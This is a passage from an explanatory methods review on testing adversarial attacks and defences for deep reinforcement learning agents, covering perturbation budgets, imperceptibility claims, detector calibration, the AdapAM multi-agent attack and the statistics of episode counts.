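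The SA-RL result is more worrying. SA-RL learns the perturbation by trial and error. In principle it can find the strongest attack, but on images it has far too much to learn, and in these tests it hadn't converged after the same number of training steps as PA-AD. A failed attack and a robust agent produce the same score, so a tester should first check that the attack does serious damage to an undefended agent.

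Sweeps also take more compute with learned attacks, because the tester may have to retrain the attacker at every ε. Testers are therefore tempted to use a few widely spaced budgets, but a Pong agent can go from winning every point to losing nearly all of them between two neighbouring budgets.

### Who checked that it was imperceptible?

Huang and colleagues write that their small perturbations "do not interfere with human perception". At ε = 0.001 this claim needs no testing, because an ordinary 8-bit display can't show the difference. But their sweep includes larger budgets, for which the claim would have to be tested with human viewers.

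*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* claims that perturbations within its ℓ2 limits, 1.5 for Atari and the control tasks and 2.0 for football, are hard to notice. It supports this with similarity scores for still frames from two Atari games, not with viewers' judgements. The comparison does not include football.

Resolution also affects how easily people notice a perturbation. The attacker alters the agent's 84 × 84 grey input, which nobody normally watches. Unenlarged, a frame of that size is about two centimetres wide on a typical monitor, so faint grain is easy to miss. If someone enlarges it to fill the screen, each altered value becomes a visible square. Still frames also don't show flicker, which people notice quite easily at Pong's 15 decisions a second.

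Image-similarity scores such as mean squared error don't distinguish visual noise from a false game object. Suppose an attacker draws a second ball in Pong by changing seven pixels of a 7,056-pixel frame from black to white. The mean squared error is 7/7,056, or about 0.001. Grain of eight grey levels over the whole frame has about the same error, although it just looks like a bad screen. A limit on the error would therefore allow both changes or rule out both.

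In some tests, "imperceptible" has no meaning because the agent doesn't receive an image. Sun and colleagues describe their attacker as adding imperceptible noise, but one of their targets is a Hopper agent that receives only 11 numbers. Detectability there depends on whether a monitor checking those numbers would notice the noise.

In a proper viewer study, people would watch pairs of clips, one attacked and one not, at the size and speed an operator would see, and identify the attacked one. The study would need many trials. If viewers pick correctly in 55 out of 100, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, a range that includes both pure guessing and a useful ability to spot the attack. With 1,000 trials, the margin shrinks to about three percentage points. The small study by Franzmeyer and colleagues used clips of two control tasks, so it can't support a claim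 about Atari frames.

### Calibrating to a detector

A tester can instead set the limit based on what a detector flags, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did when they adjusted their attack's divergence limit in each control task. This ties the budget to an actual defence, but the resulting number is specific to that detector and its observation period.

The largest allowable ε depends on how many steps the monitor combines. Take the hypothetical monitor from earlier, with its 3% false alarm rate, and suppose the tester allows the largest ε that it detects no more than 10% of the time. If the monitor tests each step separately, the attack can shift each reading by 0.6 standard deviations. If it sums the readings over 1,000 steps, the limit falls to 0.019, about 32 times smaller, and over 4,000 steps it halves again. A budget that is "undetectable" in single frames can therefore be easy to detect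 over a whole match. A better detector published later would lower all three limits.

### A study that reports both size and detection

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both the size of their perturbations and how well a detector caught the resulting behaviour. They attacked teams of agents in eight environments: four battles in the strategy game StarCraft, two football scenarios and two simple navigation tasks.

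Their attack, AdapAM, first trains imitations of the target agents from records of what they saw and did, instead of using the agents' own networks. At each step, a second network chooses which single agent to attack and which action would hurt the team most. The attack then uses the imitation's gradients to find a small perturbation that induces that action, and feeds the perturbation to the real agent. Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, although they let the attacker take over agents' actions while the attack is being trained.

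The attack minimizes the ℓ2 size of each perturbation, and the paper reports the resulting ℓ∞ size, so the size is a result of the attack, not a setting. The printed formula for the ℓ∞ size lacks absolute values, presumably by mistake, and would miss decreases. The detector predicts how each agent should act, without using the observations, and flags actions that don't fit. Its F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

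These results are for two StarCraft battle scenarios, one with 8 agents and one with 27, with attacks at every step. Without an attack, the teams won 100% and 94% of their battles, respectively.

| Attack | 8 agents: wins | Size | F1 | 27 agents: wins | Size | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 0% | 0.12 | 0.59 | 28% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Lin (2020) | 32% | 0.15 | 0.69 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.62 |
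| AMCA | 17% | 0.21 | 0.64 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| MASafe | 6% | 0.33 | 0.86 | 23% | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| AMI | 25% | none | 0.77 | 39% | none | 0.65 |

Lin's 2020 method (a different Lin from the one who developed the strategically timed attack) always targets the same agent. AMCA selects important agents, MASafe adds random perturbations to every agent's observations, and AMI directly controls one agent's actions.

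Perturbation size is not a good guide to detection, because the two measures rank the attacks differently. They agree on the extremes, since AdapAM has the smallest perturbations and the lowest F1 in all eight environments and MASafe has the highest of both. But Lin's perturbations are smaller than AMCA's in every environment, and the detector still scores higher against Lin. AMI doesn't perturb any observation, yet only MASafe is easier to detect. A detector that monitors actions responds to how strangely an agent behaves, so perturbation size affects detection only indirectly.

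AdapAM's own results show the same thing across environments. Its perturbations are more than 50% larger in the 27-agent battle than in the 8-agent one, but the F1 score for detecting the attack falls from 0.59 to 0.36.

Part of that fall may come from the F1 score itself. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacked agents at each step and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If every agent is under attack, there can be no false alarms, and F1 is 0.89. If the attacker targets one agent in 8, F1 is 0.74, and with one in 27 it drops to 0.52, because false alarms from the 26 healthy agents outnumber the correct detections. The detector is equally good in all three cases. If Chen and colleagues counted in this way, their scores exaggerate how conspicuous MASafe is and how stealthy AdapAM is in large teams. The comparison between AdapAM and Lin's attack is fairer, since both target one agent at a time,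 and AdapAM still does better. Reporting the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate would have avoided the problem.

### How much ten episodes can show

Huang and colleagues averaged each return over ten episodes, as did Tekgul and Marchal. The uncertainty of such an average is roughly the standard deviation between episodes divided by √10. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per result for their Atari agents, so their standard deviations can be used to estimate how uncertain a ten-episode average would have been.

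Against an A2C agent in Breakout, at ε = 0.0005, MinBest left an average score of 86 with a standard deviation of 104, and PA-AD left 44 with a standard deviation of 62. With ten episodes each, the standard errors would be

$$\frac{104}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 33, \qquad \frac{62}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 20, \qquad \text{and for the difference} \quad \sqrt{33^2 + 20^2} \approx 38.$$

The difference of 42 points is then only 1.1 standard errors, so ten episodes couldn't reliably tell the two attacks apart, even though PA-AD leaves the agent with only about half the score that MinBest does. With 1,000 episodes the same difference is 11 standard errors. About 65 episodes per attack would give an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. (These scores are so skewed that the normal approximation is rough. Resampling the recorded episodes would give better intervals.)

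Win counts are also imprecise when there are few games. An agent that loses none of ten games could still have a true loss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Running more episodes also doesn't reduce the error that comes from luck in training. Two agents trained in the same way from different random weights can differ a lot in robustness. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 4 points between such agents and 6 points between one agent's episodes. A hundred episodes with a single agent then give a standard error of 4.0 for the training method, while ten episodes with each of ten agents give 1.4 for the same amount of play. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 PPO agents of each kind per task, and for DDPG they reported the agent with the median result out of 11 training runs.

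Papers should also specify what the number after ± means. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* averages over ten "runs" and reports an average of 19.83 for the Pong DQN. Match scores are whole numbers, so an average of ten matches would have at most one decimal. Each run must therefore contain several matches, and the ± could describe the spread between matches or between averages of matches. In Breakout, the paper reports 355.83 ± 0.89 for an unattacked agent, whereas Sun and colleagues' A2C agent scored 356 ± 79. The agents differ, but the second spread is about 90 times larger, which suggests that the two ± figures measure different things.

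The same paper's tables contain a more serious problem. For Q\*bert, all 36 average scores under attack (nine attacks on four agents) are identical to two decimal places in the white-box and black-box columns, although the standard deviations differ. For Space Invaders, 35 of the 36 averages match. Separate noisy experiments don't produce so many identical averages, so somebody probably copied the averages from one set of columns into the other. The black-box results for those two games are best ignored. Publishing the score of every episode would let readers catch such errors and compute their own intervals.

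### A sound test of a defence

Someone who wants to know whether a defence works, and against which budgets, could proceed as follows.

1. **Describe the attack completely.** Report the norm, the range of the input values, the point in the pipeline where the perturbation enters and the share of steps under attack. Record the size of the perturbations the attack actually used as well as the cap.
2. **Sweep widely.** For Atari, budgets of 0, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels run from below what an 8-bit image can store to well past the point where undefended agents collapse. Add values wherever a curve moves quickly, and continue until a larger budget no longer lowers the return.
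3. **Include random noise at every budget.** If noise does as much damage as the attack, the agent is simply fragile or the attack is poor. The noise needs a description too. Zhang and colleagues report that a robust Hopper agent kept its full 3,709 points under random noise at ε = 0.075, while Sun and colleagues give 2,710 for what appears to be the same agent at the same ε. One possible reason is that noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε is smaller on average than noise that always takes one of the two extremes.
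4. **Use several strong attacks, at least one of them adaptive.** An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimizes against it, for example by computing gradients through the filter or by adding the detector's score to its own loss.
5. **Fix the false alarm rate.** Set the detector's threshold on unattacked episodes, then check it on others. With 300 of them, a measured rate of 3% is accurate to about two percentage points.
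6. **Measure return and detection on the same episodes.** The tester can then work out the net damage episode by episode for any assumed response to an alarm.

Sun and colleagues' Walker results show why testing with one attack isn't enough, even at a fixed ε of 0.05. They compare Zhang and colleagues' robust PPO with a version of ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary. Zhang and colleagues' agent scores 3,808 to ATLA's 3,239 under the Robust Sarsa attack, but 2,908 to 3,663 under SA-RL. Its average over five attacks is slightly higher than ATLA's, but its worst result, 1,042 under PA-AD, is lower than ATLA's worst, 1,224. Since a real attacker can choose the method, the worst result is the one to report.

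The best possible attack never weakens as the budget ε grows, so if the agent's measured return rises with ε, the attack being used has become less effective. The lowest return found at any budget up to ε is then a better estimate of the agent's robustness at ε than the return measured at ε alone.

### Reading the two curves

Suppose a tester runs this procedure on two defences for a Pong agent and gets the invented results below. Defence A trains the agent to ignore small perturbations. Defence B is less thorough but has a more sensitive detector. Both detectors have a false alarm rate of 3%.

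| ε in grey levels | A: return | A: detection rate | A: points lost undetected | B: return | B: detection rate | B: points lost undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 3% | 0 | 18 | 3% | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 4% | 0 | 16 | 15% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 8% | 0.9 | 10 | 45% | 4.4 |
| 4 | −15 | 40% | 21.6 | 2 | 85% | 2.4 |
| 8 | −21 | 90% | 4.2 | −8 | 99% | 0.3 |
| 16 | −21 | 100% | 0 | −15 | 100% | 0 |

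The return columns show returns when nobody acts on alarms. If an alarm prevents the whole loss, the net damage is the points lost undetected, measured from each defence's unattacked return.

At the conventional budget of one grey level, defence A looks flawless and defence B looks mediocre, but at four grey levels A loses 21.6 points and B only 2.4. A researcher who tested at only one budget would recommend whichever defence did better at that budget.

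The curves are most informative where the return has already fallen but detection is still low. For A, this happens somewhere between two and four grey levels, so the tester should add budgets in that range. The attacker's true peak gain could be higher than 21.6 points. For B, detection rises along with the damage, and the attacker's best budget in the table gains only 4.4 points.

Whether B is the better choice also depends on how common attacks are, because B gives up three points in every ordinary match. If attackers always use the best budget in the table, B has the higher average return once they attack more than about 17% of matches. If they can't exceed two grey levels, A is better at any rate of attack. If nobody acts on the alarms, only the return columns matter, and a strong attacker defeats both A and B.

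In Tekgul and Marchal's Pong measurements, the ranking of two defences reversed when the budget doubled. Under the universal perturbation, the robustly trained agent finished about 20 points ahead of the agent with the Visual Foresight defence at ε = 0.01, and 30 points behind it at ε = 0.02.
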